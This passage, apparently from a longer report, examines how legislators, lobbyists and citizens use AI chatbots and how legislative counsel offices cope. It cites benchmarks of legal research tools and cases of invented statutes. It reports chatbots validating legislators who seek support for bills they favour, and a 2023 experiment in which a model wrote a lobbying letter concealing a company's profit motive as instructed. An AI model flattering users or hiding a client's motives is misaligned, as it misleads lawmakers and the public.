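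Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, pastes language from a bill into a chatbot and asks which other states have it in law, according to the Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). He said in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) that research that used to take him hours now takes minutes, and that legislators have "a lot of workload and no staff to help you out." His Democratic colleague Stephanie Sawyer Clayton partly disagrees, saying that legislative staff exist to do some of this work, especially summaries and quick data. Kansas had between 300 and 499 legislative staff in 2021, or two to three per legislator, which supports her point. But she also blamed the pace of the session for members' use of chatbots. In one week in February, the House voted on 113 bills in two days, too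 fast for a shared research office to brief every member.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these surveys of state law are. They asked AI research tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about states' unemployment insurance laws and compared the answers with a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. STARA, a system that researchers built specifically for searching statutes, was right 83% of the time.

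The two commercial tools erred in opposite ways. Half of the laws that Westlaw's tool reported were not on the department's list, while the LexisNexis tool found only 29% of the laws on the list. A legislator using Westlaw's tool might tell a committee that a bill copies common practice when few states have tried it, while one using the LexisNexis tool might think a common idea was new.

The government lawyers made mistakes too. They listed ten states with programs or laws that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits, and STARA found five more. After the researchers corrected for such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so those tools may be somewhat better than they appear. AI has also improved since the test. Few legislators can get six months of work from federal lawyers, and a quick survey with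 some errors may be better than none.

### Invented statutes and answers that nobody checks

Errors matter more when they are hard to notice. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, told Hult he asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue, and it cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, which has no such law either. McCullough caught the error because his office publishes the state's laws. Hoheisel has also found invented material, most often in case law.

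Kent Roe, a farmland appraiser who sits in South Dakota's House for up to 40 days a year, runs all his bill drafts through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. As a safeguard, he asks the same question about ten times. If nine of the ten answers are very similar, he takes this as a sign that the tool is working.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps if its errors are independent. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, for example, the majority of eleven answers would be right 92% of the time. But Afane and colleagues found that AI tools confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions in statutes. A model that misreads an exception once will probably misread it the same way on the next ten attempts, so Roe's test would give him more confidence in a wrong answer.

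Fluent writing makes checking harder still. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes how language models performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did very well on style and language but all scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Yet at first glance, even the examiners thought the judgments they wrote looked legally correct. Newer models would surely score higher, but they also write at least as convincingly.

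Some legislatures have staff to catch these errors. In April 2026, Idaho's Legislative Services Office told its researchers to check every figure and statement in AI output by hand before using it, McNally reports. Legislators without staff have to do that checking themselves, which uses up some of the time AI saved. On technical subjects, many legislators could not do it at all. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2026), from Rutgers University, found that few state legislators have a background in science, technology or health care. It recommends adding more people with that expertise to legislative staff.

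Review by legislative counsel catches some errors in bill text before a vote, but it is a much weaker check on statistics in floor speeches. Al Novstrup read parts of an AI summary aloud to the South Dakota House in support of a bill on ivermectin, after saying he was not qualified to know the answer.

### Checking lobbyists' claims

Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings. She told The Economist, "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies." Lobbyists who know a member can check a claim within a minute have reason to be more careful, even if the member rarely does.

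This is one legislator's account, though. If a chatbot invented a statute during a hearing, it could make an honest witness look like a liar. The method also works best for claims about public facts, such as what Maine's law requires. A chatbot can't check a company's claim that a bill would force it to close a plant if the only evidence is in the company's own financial records.

AI could help in a similar way before a legislator signs on to a model bill. Patrick Hope's colleagues in Virginia and Thomas Murt in Pennsylvania signed on to model bills they knew little about. A chatbot could have read the full text for them and listed who stood to lose, and it might have recognized a well-known model bill. This seems a more promising use than drafting, because it takes a few minutes and a mistake leads only to an unnecessary question.

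But this benefit depends on the legislator asking a skeptical question. Priestley told McQue that chatbots' tendency to validate their users is a problem for legislators, who are often trying to build a case for something they already want to pass. A sponsor who asks for the best arguments for an asbestos bill will get them, much as ALEC would have supplied them.

### Would legislators use fewer model bills?

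The argument that AI will replace lobbyists' help rests on the claims that legislators use model bills because they lack capacity and that AI gives them that capacity.

Committee leaders took a smaller share of their bills from ALEC than other members did, but this evidence for the first step is only a correlation. *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) compared legislators within the same state, which rules out differences between states as the explanation. But committee leaders also have seniority, an established agenda and allies in the chamber. A chatbot provides none of these, so the difference between the two groups is closer to an upper limit on what AI could achieve than to a forecast.

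Another limit is that many conservatives introduce ALEC's bills because they agree with them. More research help would not necessarily change their minds, and it might even strengthen their case.

The second step assumes that legislators lack only research and text. AI provides both and can help with some other work. A Republican aide told The Washington Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. But ALEC offers contacts as well as text. A first-term member with a good draft from Grok still needs colleagues to vote for it. ALEC can introduce that member to legislators who have passed the same bill elsewhere, and its companies can lobby for it.

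John Hughes's bill in South Dakota is a small example. Hughes, a lawyer who does not specialize in property tax, had drafted a bill creating a new class of taxable property, and he had Grok rework it to fit the state's existing system. He told the House Taxation Committee that he was "astounded" by the result. The committee still rejected the bill that morning, though many bills with lobbyists behind them fail too.

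AI can also lead legislators to organized interests, as it led Priestley to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This is still better than getting a finished text from a lobbyist, because she had compared several states' laws and chosen whom to ask. Her case suggests that AI may change how legislators use outside groups more than whether they use them.

Even if AI makes original bills easier to write, legislators may introduce more model bills too. Suppose a legislator has 60 hours for bills in a session. An original bill takes 30 hours and an adapted model bill takes 5, so she writes one original and adapts six model bills. With AI, an original takes 6 hours and an adaptation takes 3, so she might write six originals and adapt eight model bills. She would look more independent because adaptations fell from 86% of her bills to 57%, but the groups that wrote the model bills would have two more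 bills before the legislature.

### Copying old laws and losing the skill to write new ones

A chatbot asked to draft a bill will draw on existing laws. The law professor Ryan Calo warned McQue that saving time this way may lead to conformity with past practice. Some of that practice came from organized interests. A legislator who asks how other states handle asbestos claims may get a draft based on laws that began as ALEC model legislation, and could sincerely call it a survey of state law.

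Asking the chatbot where each law came from would reduce this problem, at least for model bills that journalists have already identified. It would not help with model bills that were never published by the groups that wrote them.

Calo also told NPR that reliance on AI could cause a "de-skilling" of lawmakers, who may never learn to write laws. Legislators who would otherwise have copied a model bill have little skill to lose. The greater danger is probably to staff. Interns and junior lawyers learn by writing bad drafts that someone corrects, which is one reason Priestley worries about replacing entry-level attorneys. In a state with about 60 people to do research and drafting, losing a few experienced drafters would be serious, and the damage might not be noticed for years.

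Writing a bill also forces people to make decisions. Anyone drafting a rule against flying drones over farms without consent has to decide whether a tenant farmer can give that consent or only the landowner can. A chatbot's draft will include an answer, and the sponsor may not notice that there was a choice. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is warning about this kind of problem when he says that legislators might "abdicate to AI tools." Sponsors can also miss the choices made in a model bill, but the group behind the bill usually knew which answer it wanted.

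Nobody seems to have measured whether legislators or their staff write worse bills after relying on AI. Hoheisel uses chatbots regularly but worries that they "take away independent thought."

### An experiment that could settle it

The best test would randomly assign legislators who have no personal staff to three groups before a session. The first would get a good AI research tool with training, the second a part-time human researcher, and the third neither until the following year. Including the human researcher would help separate whether capacity matters from whether AI can provide it. If the human researcher reduced legislators' use of model bills and the AI tool did not, capacity would matter but AI would be a poor substitute for it. If neither made any difference, lack of capacity would probably not be the main reason legislators use these bills.

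Researchers would need to count the bills that come from outside groups and measure their share of each legislator's total. They could not rely on searches for reused text, which miss reworded copies. Confidential interviews and access to the drafting requests sent to legislative counsel would be much better evidence. They should also record who testified for each bill and who recruited its supporters, in case legislators stopped taking text from lobbyists but kept relying on them for other help.

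One small state would have too few legislators for the study. If the share of a legislator's bills that comes from outside organizations has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across legislators, each comparison group would need about 100 legislators to give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. South Dakota has only 105 in total. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 1,100 per group, so several states would have to take part.

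Researchers also could not stop the third group from using free chatbots, and legislators help each other, as Roe did when he ran Hughes's bill through Grok. Both problems would make the AI tool's effect look smaller than it is. The experiment could still measure how much a better tool and training add to what legislators can already get for free, which a legislature with a small budget needs to know when deciding whether to pay for them.

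A cheaper study could use the dates on which legislatures gave staff AI tools. Iowa's House deployed a bill-analysis system called Legible in its 2025 session, and McNally reports that the Massachusetts legislature quietly gave its staff Microsoft Copilot that summer. Researchers could compare changes in sponsorship of model bills after such dates with trends in states that had not yet bought AI tools. If the substitution argument is right, use of model bills should fall most among members who had the least help. But legislatures that buy AI early may also be improving their staff in other ways, and Massachusetts already had between 500 and 999 staff in 2021. The method also would not work in the states where AI could make the most difference, because members there are using Grok on their own and researchers have no starting date to use.

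## What AI offers lobbyists and advocacy groups

Lobbyists can use the same chatbots as legislators, and many can also buy software made for their work. FiscalNote sells its PolicyNote platform to both government agencies and the people who lobby them. According to McQue, the platform sends alerts about new bills, helps draft legislation and forecasts how bills will fare. How much small groups gain from AI compared with large ones varies a lot from one lobbying task to another.

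### Tracking bills

A lobbyist first has to find out what the legislature is considering, which used to mean sitting in committee rooms or paying someone else to do it. Lobbyists now use AI to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, so one person can follow many committees in several states. Gongwer's *The Lobbyist's AI Moment* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such tools, describes software that picks out each mention of a client's issue and the lawmakers who spoke about it.

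For FiscalNote's *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), the company surveyed 181 people who work in lobbying and public policy. Of these, 73% used tracking tools, and 43.5% spent five hours a week or less finding and following legislation. The report also compares some answers with the previous year's:

| Answer | Previous survey | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for brainstorming | 29% | 57% |
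| Uses AI to analyze and summarize bills | 30% | 54% |
| Uses AI to understand the impact of new legislation | 18% | 33% |
| Works mainly at the state level | 24% | 63% |

A profession doesn't move from Washington to the states in one year, so the jump in state-level work probably means the two surveys reached different kinds of people. That difference may also explain some of the changes in the other rows, including the growth in AI use.

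Small groups probably gain more from using AI to track bills than from using it for any other task. Chris Moffatt Armes, founder of the Canadian tracking platform PoliTraQ, told Cnockaert (2026), in *AI in lobbying*, that AI gives more capacity to small teams, nonprofits and people who work alone. One search by meaning can replace dozens of keyword searches and find bills they would have missed. Armes has a product to sell, but his reasoning is sound. A trade association with a tracking department saves some salaries, while a tenants' group that never had anyone to read bills can oppose some it would otherwise have discovered only after they passed.

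### Finding the provisions that affect a client

The first published test of an "AI lobbyist" is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked an OpenAI model from November 2022 whether bills in Congress were relevant to specific companies. Nay gave the model each bill's title, official summary and subjects, and the company's description of itself from its annual report. The model had to answer yes or no, explain its reasoning and state its confidence.

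The model correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 pairs. In most pairs the bill was irrelevant, so answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, only about 20 pairs fewer. OpenAI's previous model scored 52.2%. Nay describes the newer model as relatively well calibrated, which seems generous, since it was right on 79% of the 433 pairs where it reported more than 90% confidence.

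For each relevant bill, the model also wrote a letter to the sponsor. Its letter for Alkermes, a drug company, warmly supported a bill that would have had Medicare negotiate drug prices, which showed little grasp of what a drug company would want. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and that the letter should justify its proposals with broader reasons. The new letter hid the company's motive as instructed. It still praised the bill but asked that negotiators take the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing into account.

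The technical limits of this experiment no longer apply. Nay's model could not take in the longer official summaries, so it had to summarize them first. By January 2025, as Sanders and Schneier noted, AI systems could reason over thousands of pages at once. A lobbyist can now give a model the whole bill and the client's contracts, and ask which section would cost the client money.

Researchers also use AI to predict coalitions. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), models play the parties with a stake in a bill, and each assesses whether the bill would benefit or harm its party. The models then see the other parties' positions, exchange messages of up to 150 characters with possible allies, and answer again. A lobbyist could use such a simulation to guess who might join a campaign before calling anyone, though the quality of a guess about a real trade association is limited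 by the quality of the model's description of it.

Nay thought cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organizations. He may be right about this task, because a tenants' group can usually tell from a bill's text how it would affect tenants once someone points to the right page. But he also expected AI to produce better results with a company's internal data, and large companies have a lot of it. He also wrote that campaign donations are arguably more influential than any of the writing tasks he tested.

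### Drafting a bill and adapting it to fifty states

Gongwer's guide says that AI can cut the first draft of an amendment or of testimony from hours to minutes. Seth Chase, who runs government affairs for an association of obstetric and neonatal nurses, said in FiscalNote's *State of Government Affairs 2025* that he uses ChatGPT to draft faster and to write different messages for different audiences. He still checks the drafts for accuracy, and he doesn't think AI has improved his writing. Some groups have chatbots write whole bills for Congress, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which summarizes reporting by Politico.

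Adapting a model bill to each state takes work. If the farm lobby wants its drone clause in every state, each version has to fit that state's definition of a farm, its classes of offense and the agency that would enforce the rule, and it has to refer to existing sections of the state's code. A chatbot can produce fifty versions in a day. But Afane and colleagues found that commercial AI research tools made many mistakes about what state laws contain, and a wrong reference could embarrass the legislator who introduces the bill. A national association can pay a lawyer in each state to check its version, which a small group usually can't afford.

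A national group can also use this ability in all fifty states, while a tenants' group in Ohio needs it for only one. The Ohio group can have a chatbot fit the country's best tenants' law to Ohio's code, which is a real gain for a group that could never have paid for that work. But a national group's gain grows with the number of states, so large groups benefit more from adapting bills than from any other drafting task.

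### McKay's study of amendments

Sometimes a lobbyist needs only an amendment. Suppose someone amends the drone bill to exempt "aircraft inspecting crops under a contract signed before July 1." The exemption seems like ordinary fairness toward people with existing contracts. But if only one company had such contracts by then, the amendment would protect that company from every later competitor. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for this kind of provision.

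McKay studied the US Senate Finance Committee's 2009 work on health reform, which led to the Affordable Care Act. She collected written requests from 866 interest groups and compared them with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, using plagiarism-detection software among other methods. She also traced campaign contributions from the groups and their lobbyists, and the fundraising events lobbyists hosted for senators.

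She estimated that contributions were associated with a rise from 7% to 26% in the probability that a group got an amendment it wanted, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. If a group or its lobbyist hosted a fundraiser for a senator, the odds that the senator would offer something the group had requested were at least three and a half times as high. The chairman's mark, the draft from which the committee started, met 41% of contributors' requests and 22% of other groups'.

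Most of the narrow phrases that senators put into their amendments never reached the bill, so these figures don't mean that donors wrote the Affordable Care Act. Groups also give money to senators who already agree with them, and a senator from a state with many device makers might offer an amendment for them without any contribution. McKay has some evidence against this explanation. Contributions mattered more when legislators showed no strong preference of their own, and donors who gave while the committee was deciding did better than groups that lobbied the same senators at the same time without giving. I find this fairly convincing, though a group may also donate then because it has heard that its request is going well.

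The result need not contradict Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that the richer side won only about half the time, because the two studies looked at different stages. In *Buying Amendments?*, McKay (2019) argues that contributions help most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. A committee amendment fits that description much better than a bill that needs majorities in two chambers. In her data, contributions were more closely linked to amendments than to votes and floor debate.

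All 866 groups had already put their requests in writing, so a lack of text can't explain why only some of them got amendments. A free chatbot in 2009 would have done little for the groups at 7%. It might have helped groups that never sent the committee anything, but McKay's data can't show whether it would have.

### The automatic microlegislator

The best-known forecast about AI and amendments is *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 essay by Sanders and Schneier published on Schneier on Security. It begins with a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but it came from Microsoft lobbyists who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Sanders and Schneier argue that AI could make such maneuvers much more common, and they describe a three-part system that would do so.

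A language model trained on past amendments would generate small changes to a bill and estimate whether a human reader would notice each one's effect. An economic model would calculate how much money each change was worth to the client. A model of the network of legislators, donors and lobbyists would identify whom to approach, for example by estimating whether a contribution of a given size would change a vote. The system would sort through millions of possible amendments and return a few that were profitable, inconspicuous and likely to pass.

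Generating the text is easy in 2026, since any good chatbot can write a hundred exemptions to the drone bill and identify the ones that look most innocent. The economic model is harder to build because the value of an exemption depends on contracts, competitors and court rulings, but a company can supply much of this information about itself.

The evidence that AI helps is weakest for choosing which legislator to approach. Commercial tools list committee assignments, voting records and staff, and Muhammad Ali of the Canadian firm Crestview Strategy told Cnockaert that he uses AI to summarize what a politician has said about an issue over the years. That is enough to draw up a sensible list of possible sponsors, which helps a small group as much as a large one. Predicting what will persuade a particular senator is harder. McKay found patterns in decisions that senators had already made, which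 is much easier than forecasting their next ones, although Sanders and Schneier cite her work as proof that computer models can predict the fate of amendments.

Generating millions of candidate amendments is also of limited use. Senators on McKay's committee offered 564 amendments, and each one took up some senator's time and goodwill. A lobbyist with a million options still has to choose one or two, so the system would improve the choice more than it would increase the number of amendments that pass. The number is more likely to rise in states and cities where the lobbyist was not active before. Sanders and Schneier expect this too, since winning a seat there may cost tens of thousands of dollars and a single donor can matter a lot.

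Opponents can use AI as well. A citizen group could have a model read every amendment in its state and flag narrow exemptions. It would probably flag the July 1 date in the drone amendment, but it could not identify who had signed a contract by then, because the company has not made that information public. The group also needs time to act on the warning, and an amendment can pass within hours.

Sanders and Schneier called the use of AI by moneyed interests hypothetical when they wrote, and its use for microlegislation is still only a prediction. In spring 2026 Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, knew of no specific case in which a lobbyist's AI-written text had slipped past legal review. In August, Politico reported that no bill voted on in either chamber of Congress had turned out to be entirely AI-written. Neither observation is very reassuring, because successful microlegislation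 goes unnoticed, and a lobbyist who edits a chatbot's sentence leaves no sign of the chatbot. McKay could trace amendments to groups only because the groups had sent the committee written requests.

### Calderoli's 82 million amendments

Microlegislation depends on going unnoticed. Other uses of machine-written text depend on sheer volume, and the most extreme example needed no AI at all.

In 2015 Matteo Renzi, Italy's prime minister, wanted to pass a bill replacing the Senate with a weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, tried to stop the bill with amendments. The Senate had already received 513,449 that summer, and FIRSTonline reported that printing them could cost almost a million euros. The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015) reported that Calderoli submitted 82,730,460 more on September 23.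 His software had produced them by changing punctuation marks and single letters, according to Adnkronos.

Calderoli later withdrew about 10 million of the amendments. The rest, at one minute each, would have kept the Senate busy day and night for 138 years. Pietro Grasso, the Senate's speaker, ruled them inadmissible because they would have blocked proceedings indefinitely.

The ruling was easy to defend because the amendments were obviously meaningless. A language model could write 5,000 that each changed something real, such as a date, a threshold or the composition of a committee, and a speaker who threw them all out would be rejecting some serious proposals. Nobody seems to have tried this yet in a national parliament. Usually only members can file amendments, so the tactic would mainly help opposition parties, and an outside group would need a friendly member to file for it.

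### Letters and public comments

Lobbyists have long organized letters from constituents to show that a proposal has public support or opposition. Form letters are easy to recognize and discount, but AI can give every letter its own wording. The documented cases mainly involve regulatory agencies, which ask for public comments before finalizing detailed rules under existing laws.

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted on a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails against it had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board, which normally gets only a handful of comments on an item, rejected the plan 7–5. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

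The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, overstates the evidence. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and only five replied. Three knew nothing about the emails, and two confirmed them. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them. Its chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. At that scale, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which an ordinary campaign might also achieve.

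Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The margin was two votes, so the emails could well have decided the outcome. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any such rule, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments were opposed.

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering when to start phasing out gas water heaters. A software company that uses AI sent them at least 85 letters in residents' names, and the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the work. The agency's staff recommended a year's delay. Green (2026) found in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the quarter of the campaign. The Council did not answer her questions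 about what the money was for, so the link between Chevron and the letters is suggestive but unproven. Officials in Ohio have also received apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

AI has not flooded every proceeding. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two recent proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission through the detector Pangram. It labeled 91% of them fully human and only two fully AI-generated. These were technical subjects that attracted companies and trade groups, which have little reason to simulate a crowd. A filing by the satellite company Embratel shows how such commenters may use AI instead. The sections on the company's own position looked human, while the more formulaic sections toward the end looked AI-written.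 (A chatbot, Claude, wrote the institute's post.)

AI-generated letters probably hurt groups with many members and little money. A union or a tenants' association could once show its strength by getting 500 people to write, because a company would have found that hard to imitate. If officials can't tell real letters from generated ones, they may discount all of them. Law professor Ryan Calo warned McQue that agencies may "tune out" comments for this reason. About 250 people joined the Los Angeles meeting in person or online. Such attendance is still hard to fake, but it takes up a working day for volunteers.

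### What citizens and small groups gain

The best evidence on citizens concerns comments on proposed rules. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help and some without. Participants at every level of education found the task easier with AI, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher. Ratings rose by about the same amount at every level, so the gap between more and less educated participants remained. The improvement may still matter more to people with less education, if it makes their comments good enough for officials to take seriously. But officials could expect more once everyone's comments are well written.

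In their summary, Arsenault and Kreps report that AI did not improve participants' understanding of the policy, and that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. This would be a bigger handicap with a bill than with a comment, because someone who proposes a bill has to answer a committee's questions about it.

The content of a comment also matters. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare 42.3 million comments on federal rules with the rules that agencies finally adopted. Agencies took up the commenter's wording for 10.8% of the comments matched to a provision they had modified and 26% of those matched to a provision they had added. The rate for all comments must be far lower, since most never match a change. Industry comments concentrated on economic costs and law firms' comments on legal authority, which are the kinds of argument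 agencies have to address. Individuals' comments were spread over many subjects.

A chatbot could in principle turn a tenant's complaint into an argument about legal authority. Spangher and colleagues tested how models comment on proposed rules, and the results were not encouraging. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched any claim a human had made about the same rule. About 30% of human claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 5% of the models' claims. Most models also agreed least with labor unions. The difference was modest for GPT-5, the newest model tested, which agreed with industry on 68% of comparable points and with unions on 61%. Asking the models to write as a union representative changed little.

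This is a fair test of what happens when a citizen pastes in a rule and asks for a comment. It is less informative about a union that tells a chatbot about three accidents at a particular plant and asks it to explain why the rule should cover them, because the union supplies the facts and the position and the model only has to write them up. Newer models may also do better without such help.

There is much less evidence about citizens who use AI to write whole bills. Porto Alegre passed an AI-written ordinance on water meters, but the councillor behind it could introduce it himself. A volunteer with the same text would have had to persuade a councillor first. Ballot measures don't need a sponsor, but in California, a group that wanted to put a new statute on the 2026 ballot needed 546,651 valid signatures. A chatbot can write the measure in an afternoon, but collecting that many signatures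 usually takes a lot of paid staff.

### Does access become more valuable?

Sanders and Schneier wrote that AI could not supply access or money, and concluded that it would amplify the advantages of people who already had both. Lobbyists agree that AI cannot supply access. Rob LeForte, who runs the Canadian firm First Lake Solutions, told Cnockaert that much of what matters about politicians and their staff "will never find its way online" and that lobbyists learn it over coffee and at receptions. Gongwer's guide advises lobbyists to sell relationships and judgment, because clients can now get bill summaries and hearing transcripts themselves.

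Legislators don't get more time when easier drafting brings them more bills. Lobbyists who sell their relationships with legislators therefore have a point when they say those relationships are the valuable part of their work, though they have an interest in saying so. In McKay's data, donors were already more likely than other groups to get repeat meetings with members of Congress.

However, AI may make some lobbyists' access less useful. A lobbyist who got meetings because a legislator needed someone to explain a bill is easier to replace with AI than a former colleague or a fundraiser. Small groups could gain if legislators spend less time in briefings and more time listening to people the law will affect, though legislators don't have to use the time that way.

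AI may also make it harder for new lobbyists to build relationships. Junior lobbyists traditionally start by tracking bills and writing summaries, and take on clients later. Christian von Donat, of the Canadian firm Impact Public Affairs, said he had "absolutely heard of" AI taking over such work and expected fewer openings for young people. If firms stop hiring them, contacts will stay longer with the lobbyists who already have them.

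Fees would be a good test of whether access is becoming more valuable. If it is, lobbyists with close ties to legislators should be able to charge more, while firms that mostly sell information should lose business. Lobbying firms' mixed results in the third quarter of 2026 fit that prediction, but the midterm elections were weeks away and could also explain them.

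## The offices that check draft bills

A draft from a chatbot, a lobbyist or a tenants' group normally goes to legislative counsel before a legislator introduces it. Counsel's lawyers still have to read it line by line, so easier drafting could make checking the bottleneck. The best evidence comes from the US House of Representatives, because the head of its Office of the Legislative Counsel reports on workload when he asks for his budget each year.

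### What counsel does to a draft

The law that created the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2022 Edition* (2022), directs it to help the House reach "a clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies." Its attorneys must stay neutral on policy. The office says an attorney who has written a committee's bill will routinely write amendments for members on all sides of it, and will not reveal even that a member asked for help. The law also covers advice on drafts "prepared by others", so text from lobbyists has long been part of the work.

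The attorney first finds out what the problem is and what the member wants to do about it, then drafts text that fits existing law. Many federal bills are mainly instructions for editing older statutes. A bill might strike "landowner" from a drone law and insert "landowner or tenant", which is hard to understand without the drone law at hand. The attorney has to check that the word is still there, that another section doesn't define it differently, and that the change doesn't interfere with a rule elsewhere that refers to it.

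Choosing the legal instrument can matter more than the wording. Suppose a tenants' group wants the tax system to give every renter $1,000. A $1,000 tax credit takes $1,000 off the tax of anyone who owes at least that much. A $1,000 deduction only reduces taxable income, so it saves $120 for a renter taxed at 12% and $370 for one taxed at 37%. Neither helps a renter who owes no income tax, unless the bill makes the credit refundable, meaning the government pays out whatever is left over. A grant would also reach that renter, but it needs funding and an agency to run it. If the draft says "deduction" where the group meant "credit", renters on modest incomes get about an eighth of the intended help and the richest renters get the most.

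Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, used this kind of choice as his example when he told Politico that AI "is going to miss those nuances," as TaxProf Blog reports. He may be underrating current models, which can explain the difference if someone asks. The more likely failure is that a staffer requests a bill giving renters tax relief, the chatbot writes a deduction, and nobody asks about the difference, whereas an attorney in Ballou's old office would have.

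Definitions cause similar problems. A bill that defines "State" as the 50 states can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program, according to The Next Web's summary of the Politico report. Wrong references to existing statutes are also common, but ordinary software can catch many of them. The office's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change current law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. That should catch a reference to a section that doesn't exist, but it would miss the renters' deduction because the provision fits into the tax code without difficulty.

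In tax law, drafters used to question the policy before writing any text. Ward Hussey, the main House tax drafter for much of the postwar period, first asked staff about their policy choices and the alternatives, according to TaxProf Blog, which draws on interviews by the law professors Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require bill text before its markups, the meetings where members amend a bill. Outside groups also supplied more proposals as control over drafting spread to more people. The habit of writing text before settling the policy therefore predates chatbots, though they make it much easier.

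According to the blog, AI could also restore some of the lost expertise if staff use it to work through a policy in stages instead of asking it for a finished bill. A staffer could ask a chatbot to list every decision the renters' bill requires, take the list to the member, and bring the member's answers to counsel. This would probably save counsel more time than a 20-page draft would.

### The House office's workload

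Demand for drafting was rising well before chatbots. Ballou (2024) reports in *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* that the office's separate drafts rose 36%, from 24,524 in 2017 to 33,321 in 2023, and that the average number of requests per member rose from 33 to 58. ChatGPT can explain little of this growth because it appeared only at the end of 2022.

In spring 2025, his successor reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that members introduced 10,564 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, up from 6,536 eight years earlier. The office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills in that Congress, so at least 65% of the bills it prepared were never introduced.

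In the first 60 days of the 2025–26 Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than the 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. The number of bills introduced rose by 39%, from 1,259 to 1,744.

Politico cited the 72% rise in its August 2026 report on AI drafts, but the surge did not last. The Next Web compared that figure with Burke's testimony of March 2026, which covers the first 13 months of the Congress. Over that longer period, requests rose only 5.7%, to 23,239 from 21,979 in the previous Congress. Excluding the first 60 days of each Congress, they fell about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616, assuming that Burke counted requests the same way in both years. Members seem to have sent their requests earlier rather than sending many more. A surge caused by AI should have grown during 2025 as staff got better tools.

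No source isolates AI's share of the requests, and the office has other reasons to be busy. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had accepted federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) reports Burke's testimony that the decision may be leading members to ask for more detailed bills. A more detailed bill takes longer to write but still counts as one request.

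The office has hired quickly to keep up, growing from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025. Their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1 over that period, but hiring beginners lowers the average even as it adds to the office's total experience. Multiplying the number of attorneys by their average experience gives a total of about 730 years in 2018 and 880 in 2025. However, attorneys with at least 30 years' service fell from 19% of the total to 9%, or from about nine people to seven.

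New attorneys also take up the time of experienced ones. Ballou described a two-year apprenticeship in which each newcomer typically has two senior trainers. Burke calls this a "training bottleneck", because the experts in a subject have to teach it while doing most of its drafting. Of the 11 attorneys he was bringing in during fiscal year 2025, four had worked in the office before and could start at once.

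The office had 78 attorneys by the first session of the current Congress, according to The Next Web, compared with 61 two years earlier. Based on the 13-month totals, that is about 298 requests per attorney, down from 360. The people Politico interviewed nevertheless said the office was under more pressure than in 2023. Many of the attorneys may be too new to handle a full workload, or each request may take longer than it used to.

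### Why an AI draft can take longer to fix

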